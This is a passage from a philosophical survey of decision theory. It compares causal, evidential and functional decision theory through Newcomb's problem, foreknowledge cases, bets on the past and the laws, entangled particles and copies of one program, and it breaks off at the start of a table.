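Causalists usually answer that we should choose acts for what they would bring about. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* illustrates this with two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always have the same contents. Each holds $100 if a predictor foresaw the agent taking Lefty, and $10 if it foresaw her taking Righty. She is certain that the prediction is right. According to EDT, Lefty is worth $100 and Righty $10, so she should be willing to pay almost $90 to take Lefty. A friend who could see inside the boxes would object, since she could get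 the same amount for free by taking Righty.

Gallow thinks that we are tempted by Lefty because we confuse two kinds of control. By leaning towards Lefty, the agent can make it rational to believe that there is $100 in the boxes, but she cannot put it there. An evidentialist can ask "Why ain'cha rich?" here too. Price and Liu instead question the causalist's right to say what the act would or would not bring about. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

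1. People can agree that one-boxers end up richer and still disagree about whether taking one box causes the million to be there.
2. To settle this, a causalist needs a test for causation. The test may or may not refer to rational choice.
3. Suppose it does not, as with the rule that causes never come after their effects. She must then explain why a rational agent should use only connections that pass the test. Dummett's envelopes fail this one, yet saying "Click!" still seems worth tuppence.
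4. Suppose instead that one thing causes another only if it would be rational to do the first for the sake of the second. She must then know what is rational before she can say what causes what, so CDT cannot tell her how many boxes to take.
5. Therefore either it is unexplained why causation should govern choice, or CDT must take its advice in disputed cases from another theory, presumably EDT.

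Price and Liu prefer to define causation through rational choice. With this definition, a one-boxer can say that her choice causes the million to be there, and CDT then agrees with EDT. She can instead use "cause" in the ordinary way and treat Newcomb's problem as an exception to CDT. The difference is only in wording, since she takes one box either way.

A causalist may object that someone who takes one box and finds a million would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. Price and Liu reply that this claim is just as disputable as the claim about causation. A one-boxer can insist that if she had taken both, the predictor would have left the box empty. Stipulating that causation works normally in the example does not help, because the causalist must then explain why normal causation should guide choice in such an abnormal case.

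The argument would be absurd if it allowed a smoker to say that giving up cigarettes causes him to lack the cancer gene. Price and Liu avoid this by asking who does better in the long run. People who give up smoking to lower their risk get cancer as often as smokers do and enjoy themselves less, whereas one-boxers get richer. This difference also limits what a causalist can do with Cartwright's argument, which starts from strategies that everyone agrees are effective or ineffective. The two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is an effective way to get a million.

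A causalist has answers to both parts of the dilemma. She could accept that causation depends on what it is rational to do, but argue that paying for Lefty is irrational and that the choice therefore does not cause the contents. Or she could say that a rational agent cares about what her acts bring about, and that there is no deeper explanation. An evidentialist eventually has to stop explaining too. It is not obvious why someone who wants the box to be full should choose an act because it is evidence that the box is full. The dilemma does show, however, that a causalist cannot defend two-boxing simply by pointing to the meaning of "cause".

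### Fair coins and crystal balls

Price and Liu think a comparison with chance supports their view. Lewis held that if someone knows a coin is fair, her credence in heads should normally be 0.5. He made an exception for someone whose crystal ball shows the coin landing tails. Ned Hall preferred to say that the chances themselves are strange in such a case. Lewis and Hall would both bet on tails. Only a hardliner would trust the ball and still accept an even bet on heads because the coin is fair. According to Price and Liu, two-boxers are hardliners about causation, because they refuse to act on excellent evidence when the connection between act and outcome isn't causal.

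In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) tries to show that Lewis's views conflict with each other. God offers you a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 if you bet correctly on heads and $50 if you bet correctly on tails. Satan truthfully adds that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. The expected winnings are $50 for heads and $25 for tails if you go by the coin's chances, but $1 for heads and $49.50 for tails if you go by Satan's information. Lewis's view about crystal balls therefore favours tails.

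Now suppose that you may also decline to bet, and that the coin is as likely to land heads as tails if you decline. Satan's 99% probability is then conditional on your betting, and CDT does not weight outcomes by probabilities conditional on an act. Price concludes that Lewis must use 0.5 and bet on heads. But it seems absurd that the option to turn down free money should change which bet is better.

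There is a way out for Lewis. If you will probably bet, the coin will probably land tails, and CDT can use that unconditional probability. With c for your credence that you will bet:

P(tails) = 0.99c + 0.5(1 − c)

CDT favours tails if this is greater than 2/3, which requires c, your credence that you will accept the bet, to be greater than about 0.34. Your credence should be much higher than that, because the bet is free. Price might not allow you this credence, because he thinks that you cannot predict an act while deliberating about it. But causalists who let agents predict their own choices, as in the deliberational version of CDT, can bet on tails whether or not declining is an option.

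In another of Price's examples, a coin toss at midnight decides whether the opaque box will contain a million tomorrow. The crystal ball shows the million in the box in 99% of the cases where people take one box, and shows the box empty in 99% of the cases where they take both. These figures match Newcomb's problem, and a two-boxer can give the same reply as she did there, that she would be $1,000 better off with both boxes however the coin lands. Price accepts that this reply does not work in the betting game, where someone who wins by betting on tails would have won nothing by betting on heads. This difference weakens the comparison. If you know how the coin will land, you know which bet would pay more, so a causalist can use that information to choose a bet and still take both boxes in the Newcomb version.

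### News from the future

Lewis admitted he had no firm views about agents who foresee the results of chance events. He thought these cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Gallow argues that they raise no new problem for CDT. He defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events, perhaps through an oracle who sees what will happen.

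Suppose that a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and that the oracle foresees tails. If we calculate the value of betting from the coin's chances, we get:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25

CDT would then recommend a bet that the agent knows she will lose. Gallow says the mistake is in how we work out what would happen if she bet. Her bet does not affect the coin, so we should hold the result fixed. Betting is then worth −50, so a causalist who reasons this way says she should decline, and is not a hardliner about crystal balls.

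The oracle may instead report on the agent's own act. You and your sister each have a wrapped present, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. You also have a decorative sticker, and the oracle tells you that the present you put it on will turn out to contain the toy. EDT recommends putting the sticker on your own present, and so does a theory that Christopher Hitchcock proposed as an improvement on CDT. Under CDT, it makes no difference where you put it. Gallow thinks that causalists should accept this because the sticker cannot change what is already in the presents, and that they are indifferent between Lefty and Righty for the same reason.

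CDT has more difficulty when the oracle foresees something the act does influence. A pauper about to go into battle has a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it, but armour would cost his life's savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive. Gallow assigns a value of 11 to surviving with the savings, 10 to surviving without them, 1 to dying with them and 0 to dying without them. According to EDT, buying the armour is worth 10 and not buying it is worth 11, so the pauper should keep his money.

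For CDT, we also have to consider what would have happened if he had chosen differently. If he is going to do without armour, buying it would have given him a 90% chance of surviving, worth 9. If he is going to buy it, doing without would have given him only a 10% chance, worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. With c for his credence that he will buy the armour:

U(buy) = 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c

U(do not buy) = 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

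CDT recommends buying the armour if c is greater than 0.2 and doing without it if c is less than 0.2. So according to CDT, he should buy it if he is confident that he will, and shouldn't if he is confident that he won't. Gallow thinks this is a fault in CDT, but not one that depends on foreknowledge. In his example, someone is choosing between Damascus and Aleppo, and his fairy godmother has left a cake in the city where she predicted he would go. CDT again recommends going wherever he expects to go.

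Gallow still thinks CDT evaluates the armour correctly. The pauper knows he will survive, but not that he would survive whatever he did. If he buys the armour, it very likely saves his life. An evidentialist can reply that, if the oracle is reliable, paupers who hear this news and keep their savings also survive.

Causalists themselves disagree about some foreknowledge cases. In an example from Stern, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you may as well enjoy smoking. He says that Lewis's version of CDT supports this, while Sobel's gives you a reason to abstain. Gallow supposes that nothing except smoking is likely to blacken your lungs. If you smoke, your choice is then probably what gives you cancer. If you abstain, you have good reason to think that the oracle was wrong or that you misremember her report.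 He concludes that you should not take her report for granted while deciding, because a rational decision could give you reason to doubt it. Likewise, someone choosing between $1 and $100 should take the $100 even if the oracle tells her that she will take the $1.

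## Bets on the past, the laws of nature and entangled particles

Most of the cases so far need a predictor, an oracle or a lesion to connect an agent's act with facts she cannot influence. If the laws of nature are deterministic, none of these is needed, because the laws and the state of the world at any past time together settle everything she will do. Her choice is then evidence about what the world was like long before she was born. Entangled particles provide another connection, which does not require determinism.

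### A bet on the past

Ahmed turned this idea into a bet, which *Causal Decision Theory is false* sets out in detail. Suzie must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
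|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | win $1 | lose $10 |

Suzie is a soft determinist. She believes that the past and the laws determine all her acts, but that she still acts freely, at least in the sense that it is worth deliberating and taking advice. She is also sure that she cannot influence the distant past. With p for her credence in P, CDT gives:

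U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead of Bet 2 whatever p is. But if Suzie raises her hand, nothing determined her to lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. For EDT, Bet 1 is therefore worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. Further deliberation does not help CDT. Once Suzie is sure she will take Bet 1, p is 0, and she expects to lose $1 but thinks she would lose $10 if she switched.

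Ahmed's argument has three premises:

1. If CDT is true, it gives Suzie correct advice.
2. CDT advises her to take Bet 1.
3. The correct advice is to take Bet 2.
4. Therefore CDT is false.

To support the third premise, he argues that Bet 1 is a bet against the laws of nature. Suppose P is true, which means Suzie will lower her hand. She could win $10 by raising it only if the past stayed the same and a law failed. She is certain that no law will fail, so it makes no sense for her to take the bet for that prize.

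The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. But many people would take both boxes even with such a predictor, while everyone Ahmed asked about Suzie's case, including causalists, preferred Bet 2. Suzie also doesn't have to believe in anything as outlandish as an infallible predictor. By taking Bet 1 she loses money, which a two-boxer does not, but only because she has to take one of the bets. If she could decline both and knew that she would never choose Bet 2, she would be sure that P was false, so she would decline and keep her dollar.

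Schwarz does not share Ahmed's judgement and thinks that the wording of the case encourages it. In an informal version, P is the proposition that the past causes the agent to lower her hand. P then implies that she will lower it, so it is not clear that P is outside her control. The version with a date avoids this problem, because P then depends only on the state of the world on that date. P would still be true in an imaginary world where a law failed and she raised her hand. It is harder to have a firm intuition about such a proposition.

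A causalist could instead say that if the past determines Suzie's act, she has no free choice for CDT to advise her about. Ahmed replies that a similar bet works with laws that only make acts probable. Suppose some fact Q about the distant past has a probability of 0.2 given that she raises her hand and 0.8 given that she lowers it. Raising it wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. EDT values raising it at −$0.20 and lowering it at $0.20, but CDT values raising it $2 more than lowering it, whatever her credence in Q. However, this bet is much more like an ordinary Newcomb problem with an 80% accurate predictor, and a committed two-boxer may be happy to raise her hand.

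Defenders of CDT could also avoid this problem by adopting an agency theory of causation, like the one Price and Liu favour. On such a theory, a cause is whatever an agent could use to bring something about, so Suzie's choice causes the state of the world in 10 million BC, and CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed thinks a theory on which all our acts cause their own causes is no longer about causation, but he has no further objection to anyone willing to accept it.

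### Changing the past or breaking a law

Under CDT, an agent has to consider what would happen if she did something that she will not in fact do. *Decision-making under determinism* points out that she should hold fixed whatever is outside her causal control, which includes both the past and the laws of nature. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together determine what she does, so she cannot hold both fixed and suppose a different act.

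Lewis's solution was to imagine a world that breaks an actual law. It matches the actual world until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" happens, such as the firing of one extra neuron, and the agent raises her hand. Everything afterwards obeys the actual laws. The philosopher Cian Dorr prefers an imagined world that obeys the actual laws throughout and has the same large-scale history as ours, but differs in its microscopic details all the way back. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, notes that causal decision theorists almost always work with Lewis's account.

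On Dorr's account, CDT gives Suzie the right advice, because if she had raised her hand, the distant past would have been different and P would have been false. But Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, finds a similar bet that defeats this version of CDT too. He replaces P with the proposition that the laws, together with the state the actual world was in yesterday, necessitate that the agent lowers her hand. Because this proposition specifies the actual world's state yesterday, its truth in an imagined world depends only on the laws there. On Dorr's account, the laws would be the same whatever she did, so Bet 1 dominates again, and whoever takes it still loses.

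CDT with Lewis's miracles also goes wrong when the agent bets on the laws themselves. Ahmed devised this case too, and Elga (2021) gives a simple version in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian physics, are laws without exceptions. The agent thinks D more likely true than false. She endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and she cares only about being right, which is worth 1. Suppose her credence in D is 0.9, and she thinks she is equally likely to endorse or deny D whether or not it is true.

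| | Credence | If she endorsed D | If she denied D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she endorses it | 0.45 | right | right |
| D is true and she denies it | 0.45 | wrong | wrong |
| D is false | 0.1 | wrong | right |

In the first row, she is right to endorse D. Denying it would have required a miracle, which would have made D false and her denial correct. In the second row, endorsing D would have required a miracle, which would have made her endorsement wrong. In the third, we can assume that D would have been false whatever she did. Under CDT, endorsing D is therefore worth 0.45 and denying it 0.55, so she should deny D even though she is 90% sure that it is true.

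### Elga's dilemma

Elga proves that no new way of supposing a different act will solve both problems. His proof covers every theory that values an option by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the agent gives them on the supposition that she takes the option. These theories include EDT and the usual forms of CDT, which differ in how they suppose that an agent takes an option.

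The proof needs a Newcomb problem about the same theory D. Let H say that the world's state at the start of 1900 was one from which, given D, it follows that the agent now raises her hand. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true and an extra $1,000 if she does not raise her hand. Not raising it is like taking both boxes, since it is worth $1,000 more whether or not H is true. The three premises are:

1. An agent who thinks D more likely true than false should endorse it when she bets on the laws.
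2. In the Newcomb problem about H, she should keep her hand down, however small the extra payment is compared with the prize.
3. Some theory of this averaging kind gives the right advice in both cases.

The following table gives her probabilities on each supposition. Two entries are zero because, if D is true, she raises her hand exactly when H is true.

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
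|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she does not | 0 | d | e | f |

By the first premise, endorsing D must be more likely to be right than denying it, so a is greater than d + f. By the second, H must be no more probable if she raises her hand than if she keeps it down, since otherwise a large enough prize would make raising it better. So a + b is at most d. These inequalities contradict each other, because the first implies that a is greater than d and the second implies that it is not.

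Elga also shows what happens if a causalist holds both the past and the laws fixed. H must then be equally probable on either supposition, so a + b = d. D must be too, so a = e, and both equal the agent's credence in D. The second row adds up to 1, so 2a + b + f = 1, and a cannot be more than one half. The agent can therefore hold both fixed only if her credence in D is no more than one half.

Dorr's way of changing the past and EDT both reject the second premise, and CDT with miracles rejects the first. Elga, a causalist, finds each premise so attractive that he would prefer not to choose. Ralph Wedgwood's "benchmark theory" is one of the few theories that avoid this choice by rejecting the third premise, but it has counterexamples of its own.

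### Beliefs that shift with the decision

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco replies that the agent need not have the same credences in both problems by the time she acts. Her example is a woman who lives in Hoboken. A reliable predictor has left her $10 there if it foresaw her staying, or $15 in nearby Secaucus if it foresaw her going. If she is 75% sure that she will stay, CDT values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. But if she sets off and becomes sure that she will reach Secaucus, CDT values going at nearly $15 and staying at almost nothing.

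Fusco treats the laws as a predictor of this kind. In the bet on the laws, the agent can become confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true. In the Newcomb problem, she becomes confident that she will keep it down and that H is false. Elga's proof assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems, which Fusco denies.

This does not seem to be enough. If the agent still regards the past as outside her influence when she bets on the laws, H has to be equally probable on either supposition, so a + b = d. Endorsing D is worth a, and denying it is worth d + f, which is at least as much, whatever credences her deliberation leads to. In the example above, becoming sure that she will endorse D raises the value of endorsing it from 0.45 to 0.9, but it also raises the value of denying it from 0.55 to 1.

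For Fusco's reply to work, the agent has to hold the laws fixed when she bets on them, and hold the past fixed in the Newcomb problem. Elga mentions this option, and McNamara develops a version of CDT along these lines, based on the fact that what we hold fixed varies with context. Suppose Fred stood at the edge of a roof and then stepped back. It seems true that if he had jumped, he would have died. But someone who knows that Fred is not suicidal can say that he would have lived, because he would have jumped only if there had been a net. Both speakers are right, because the first holds fixed that there was no net and the second holds fixed that Fred was not suicidal.

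It is less clear how a decision could fix the context. Elga doubts that there is a general rule, especially for choices that combine the two problems. Fusco considers an agent who faces both at once, with $1,000 for keeping her hand down and a separate prize for being right about D. Fusco thinks the agent should go for the larger prize. That is sensible advice, but the agent has a stake in both H and D, and she can't hold both fixed.

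### Leaving out unlawful outcomes

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep Lewis's version of CDT but ignore some of the outcomes it considers. In their example, Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she is 99% sure is true. If it is true she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false she loses $10. She also knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not bet. CDT values the bet at:

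0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9,899.90

But she cannot win unless a law fails. Sandgren and Williamson think that betting in the hope of winning would be wishful thinking. In their selective CDT, the agent therefore sets aside any outcome that she knows would break a law, adjusts her credences to what remains, and then applies the usual formula. Simone is then certain to lose $10 if she bets, so she declines. Suzie is certain to lose $1 on Bet 1 and gain $1 on Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, none of the four outcomes would break a law as far as the agent knows, so she still takes both boxes.

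In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon (2022) grants that the theory avoids Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that it can recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. Elga's problem about H shows how it might fail to do so. If the agent is certain of D, she knows that the laws of nature rule out keeping her hand down when H is true and raising it when H is false. Under the theory, the only remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 if she raises her hand and $1,000 if she keeps it down, so the theory recommends raising it, which is equivalent to one-boxing.

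Kment's objection is more damaging, because it concerns a bet on the past like Suzie's, which the theory was meant to handle. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of tails. By raising her hand, the agent bets that either P is true or the coin landed heads. By lowering it, she bets that P is true and the coin landed tails. Either bet pays $1 if she wins and nothing if she loses. She can lawfully win or lose both, depending on the coin, so she has no outcome to set aside. With p for her credence in P, selective CDT gives the same values as CDT:

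U(raise) = p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.4

U(lower) = 0.6p

So it advises her to raise her hand. But if she raises it, P is false and she wins only on heads, 40% of the time, whereas if she lowers it, P is true and she wins 60% of the time. Selective CDT removes outcomes that would always break a law, but here only one of the two ways of winning is such an outcome.

The theory does not solve the bet on the laws either. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame that problem on the standard way of judging what would happen if an agent acted differently. As Kment explains, one of their suggestions is to imagine a world where the agent acts differently but the past and the laws are as they actually are. This departs greatly from the usual approach, because no such world is possible. Their other suggestion is that the bet is not a genuine decision.

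Joyce argues similarly about bets on the past. He says that if a deterministic theory is true, the agent has only one option, so she should assess her options on the assumption that it is false. Kment gives an example where this seems disastrous. Someone who is nearly sure of determinism can bet on it, winning $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Or she can bet against it, winning $1 if it is false and losing $1,000,000 if it is true. By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it to win a dollar.

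### Kment's mixture of EDT and CDT

According to Kment, CDT goes wrong by considering worlds in which facts the agent cannot affect differ from how they actually are. He thinks she should hold all these facts fixed and evaluate each option on the assumption that they leave it open to her. This gives the same values as EDT if she is sure that the facts determine her act, and the same values as CDT if she is sure that they do not. If she is unsure, the value of an option is a weighted average of its EDT and CDT values.

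Suzie therefore takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance the million is there. If she is certain her act is not determined in advance, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. If she is certain her act is determined in advance, taking one box is worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 11,000.

Kment presents the theory as doing justice to both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's cases, but it leaves much less of the case for two-boxing than this suggests. Say that the agent has a credence of only 0.01 that her act is determined, and thinks that she is equally likely to take one box or both in either case. When she evaluates one-boxing, she leaves out the possibility that the facts determine her to two-box, so the weight on EDT's value is:

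0.005 / (0.005 + 0.99) ≈ 0.005

The weight for two-boxing is the same, so one box is worth about 502,460 and both boxes about 498,540. With these figures, a credence in determinism of just over 0.002 is enough to favour one-boxing, so an agent should follow CDT here only if she is almost certain that nothing determines her act.

Kment considers the objection that the values change too abruptly. CDT's values apply in full if past facts give one act a chance of 0.9999, but EDT's apply if those facts make the act certain. He replies that the agent's probabilities also change abruptly. When both acts are possible, she can infer nothing from the assumption that an option is open, but under determinism she can infer that she will take it. This explains the abrupt change in values, though it is still strange that they depend so much on a difference nobody could detect.

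His theory can also recommend denying a deterministic theory that the agent trusts. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.6 to the deterministic theory being true and determining that she denies it, 0.1 to its being true and determining that she endorses it, and 0.3 to its being false and leaving both options open, so her credence in it is 0.7. When she evaluates endorsing it, she ignores the first possibility, so her chance of being right is 0.1 / 0.4, or one in four. When she evaluates denying it, she ignores the second, so her chance is 0.3 / 0.9, or one in three. Kment finds this verdict plausible, but it conflicts with Elga's first and second premises.

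### Entangled particles

Physicists can "entangle" pairs of particles so that measurements on them give correlated results even when the particles are far apart. Cavalcanti presents a standard entanglement experiment as a game. Alice in Amsterdam has a long row of sealed boxes, and Charlie in Brisbane has a matching row. On each box they press a red or a green button, and a marble marked +1 or −1 comes out. They press at the same moment, so no signal can travel between the boxes in time to affect the results.

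For each pair of boxes, the game's host multiplies the two numbers. He averages these products separately for each combination of buttons, writing E(red, green) for the average when Alice presses red and Charlie presses green, and so on. He then calculates:

F = E(red, red) + E(red, green) + E(green, red) − E(green, green)

If the numbers are already fixed inside the boxes, as is natural to suppose, we can call Alice's r for red and g for green, and Charlie's R and G. The formula for a single pair of boxes is then r(R + G) + g(R − G). Charlie's two numbers are either the same or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, and the total is 2 or −2. The average over many pairs therefore can't exceed 2, as long as the numbers have nothing to do with which buttons people press. The physicist John Bell found the first limit of this kind in 1964. Quantum mechanics allows F to reach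 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments routinely exceed 2.

The host offers Alice $1,000 for certain, or a chance to play and win $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8. She knows that nearly everyone who plays wins, so EDT tells her to play. CDT's advice depends on what causes the correlations, and physicists do not agree about that. Cavalcanti considers four possibilities:

| Explanation | CDT's advice |
|---|---|
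| An influence passes between the distant particles | Play |
| Alice's choice affects the particles' earlier state | Play |
| Earlier conditions make her choices and the particles' states match ("superdeterminism") | Take the $1,000 |
| The correlations have no cause | Take the $1,000, Cavalcanti thinks |

Superdeterminism makes the game most like Newcomb's problem. The numbers are already in the boxes, and they fit the buttons Alice will press. If she follows CDT, she weights the possible numbers without regard to her choice, so she expects F to be at most 2 and refuses to play, even though she has seen almost everyone else win.

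Few physicists believe in superdeterminism, but Cavalcanti argues that any credence in it creates a problem for CDT. If ε is Alice's total credence in the last two explanations, CDT's expected value for F is at most 2ε + 2.83(1 − ε). The host can always set the winning threshold between that figure and 2.83. But Alice's prize depends on whether F passes the threshold, not on its expected value. If ε is 0.1, her chance of winning according to CDT is still 90%, so playing is worth about $900,000. She should refuse only if ε is more than 0.999.

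The argument works better if the payment rises with F. Suppose a ticket costs $2,800 and pays $1,000 times F. An evidentialist expects to make about $28. If ε is 0.1, a causalist expects to lose at least $54, so she passes up an almost certain profit. Seeing other people make money does not change her mind, because all four explanations predict the same results.

The tickle defence does not apply here. An evidentialist cannot say that Alice already knows whatever links her choice to the particles, because if there are hidden numbers, nobody can learn them in advance. Cavalcanti points out that someone who knew them could send signals faster than light.

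A causalist can avoid the problem by dropping the assumption that causes work only forwards in time and no faster than light. If Alice's choice influences the distant result or the particles' earlier state, CDT gives the same advice as EDT. But she has to be confident that one of these explanations is right, since even a modest credence in superdeterminism makes her refuse the ticket. She could also refuse it and say, as Lewis did about the million, that the profit was never available to her. Her bets would then depend on which explanation she believes, even though no experiment could distinguish between them.

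## Dependence between copies of one program

Some critics of CDT agree with causalists that an agent should ask how the world would differ if she chose differently, not just what her choice is evidence for, but they think CDT's answer is incomplete. If two computers run the same program on the same inputs, their outputs match, and this is not a coincidence even though neither output causes the other. Ordinary causal models leave out this dependence, and FDT tries to include it.

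### Cutting an act off from its causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents causal beliefs with a graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. Air pressure, for example, has one arrow to a barometer's needle and another to the weather. Someone who sees the needle fall should expect rain, because the needle is evidence about the pressure, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the weather. To work out the effect of pushing it, Pearl deletes every arrow that points to the needle, sets the needle to its new position, and updates only the variables downstream of it. He calls this an intervention and writes it as "do".

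In a graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to her act and to the forecast, from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box, and from both the act and the contents to her winnings. In this version of CDT, she evaluates each option by intervening on her act, which deletes the arrow from her predisposition to her act. Her act was evidence about the forecast only because of that arrow.

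Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate and that she starts out undecided, with a credence of 0.5 that the box is full. Her credence then depends on how she supposes that she takes each option:

| | Box full if she takes one | Box full if she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| She learns what she does (EDT) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| She intervenes on her act (CDT) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She intervenes on her algorithm's output (FDT) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

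CDT therefore still values taking both boxes $1,000 more than taking one. A CDT agent believes that the forecast nearly always matches her act, but when she imagines acting differently, she leaves the forecast as it was. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

Schwarz rejects the comparison in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that when a causalist imagines the agent taking one box, the agent's decision function recommends one box in the imagined world too. The box can also be empty in that world if the predictor can make mistakes. Schwarz seems right that CDT does not require impossible worlds. A stray particle could make a calculator show 3159 without changing arithmetic. But two exact copies of a deterministic program can differ in output only if one of them malfunctions, or if a law of nature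 fails in one room and not the other. The agent may be certain that neither will happen, and then it is odd for her choice to depend on what she would gain if one did.

### Three copies and a button

Vivek Hebbar gives a clearer example in *Operationalizing FDT* (2026). Someone runs a deterministic program three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button or do nothing. If at least two copies press, they win $1,000, but every press costs $1. Say that all three want the same bank account to grow. If they all press, it grows by $997. With c for a copy's credence that the other two press, CDT gives:

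U(press) = c × 997 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 998c − 1

U(do nothing) = c × 998 = 998c

Doing nothing is worth $1 more than pressing whatever c is, so according to CDT no copy should press. A single press makes the difference only if exactly one of the other copies presses, and each copy knows that this cannot happen. If a copy instead had a credence of more than 0.001 that exactly one of the others would press, CDT would recommend pressing.

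Schwarz suggests that a designer who wants copies of an agent to cooperate could keep CDT and make the copies care about each other. This works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent who cares as much about her copy's sentence as about her own does best by staying silent, whatever the copy does. It doesn't help in the button case, because the three copies already want the same thing.

### Intervening on the algorithm

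FDT keeps Pearl's method but changes the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares replace the agent's predisposition with a node for the output of her decision procedure, given her beliefs and goals. The node represents a mathematical fact, like the value of 6288 + 1048, and has arrows to everything that depends on that fact. In Newcomb's problem, this includes her act and the forecast. FDT intervenes on this node instead of on her act, as Levinstein and Soares also propose in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

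To evaluate one-boxing, the agent sets the output to "one box" and updates everything downstream. Her body takes one box, and the forecast is 99% likely to be "one box" too. If she sets the output to "both boxes", the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty. The two outputs are therefore worth 990,000 and 11,000, the same as for EDT, and FDT recommends one-boxing. FDT still recommends it once she has worked this out and is almost certain that the box is full. To evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that her procedure returns "both boxes", and on that supposition the box is probably empty, however confident she is that she will take only one.

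Yudkowsky and Soares also use the graph to answer the causal dominance argument. Two-boxing does better if we vary the act while holding the forecast fixed, but worse if we hold fixed the match between the forecast and the procedure's output. They conclude that dominance does not independently support CDT, because the theories differ on what to hold fixed. That is correct, but it doesn't settle which theory to accept, since a causalist can say the same about FDT's version of dominance.

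### Why the same agent smokes

A correlation is not enough to justify an arrow in FDT's graph. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion is like the calculators' colour. The lesion does not calculate what anyone will decide, so there is no arrow from the procedure's output to the lesion or to cancer. FDT therefore agrees with CDT that Fred should smoke.

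But the lesion makes people enjoy smoking, and an agent's desires are inputs to her procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore work through a version in which she doesn't know whether she has the lesion or whether she enjoys smoking. Smoking is worth 1,000 to people with the lesion, and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth 1,000,000 to everyone. Cancer kills 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it.

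Suppose that she does have the lesion, though she does not know it. The procedure running in her head is the one for people who enjoy smoking, and its output controls her act only if she has the lesion. With p for her credence that she has it, and assuming that she would abstain without it, the values are:

Output "smoke": p × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − p) × 990,000

Output "abstain": p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × 990,000

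The 10,000 is the expected value of a 1% chance of keeping 1,000,000. Setting the output does not change p, so smoking is better by 1,000p, or 100 if p is 0.1. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the case is contrived and unfair to EDT. If everyone followed EDT and abstained, there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They recommend that philosophers stop using the case.

They offer a simpler case that separates FDT from EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very occasionally, a cosmic ray hits her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, taking the $100 is strong evidence of a cosmic ray. EDT therefore values taking the $100 at about −$900 and recommends the $1, which confirms her expectation. FDT recommends the $100, because setting her output to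 "$100" does not make cosmic rays more likely. An evidentialist can reply that she had no good reason to expect to take the $1. That is true, but the EDT formula alone does not rule out such a belief.

### One-boxing with ordinary causes

One-boxing may be justifiable without FDT's new kind of dependence. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should one-box. His "reflexive" models include the agent's decision situation, meaning her beliefs, desires and intentions, as a cause of her act. If the predictor bases its forecast on that situation, the situation also causes the forecast. An agent who evaluates the whole situation can then favour one-boxing for causal reasons. Levinstein and Soares call this a "very non-standard version" of CDT.

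MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli make it easier to see what separates such a theory from FDT. In the graphs of *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, every ordinary variable has an extra parent that represents the mechanism behind it. The mechanism behind the agent's act is her decision rule, and the predictor's method of forecasting depends on that rule. They classify theories by which node the agent changes and by whether she conditions on it or intervenes on it:

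| Theory | What the agent does | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
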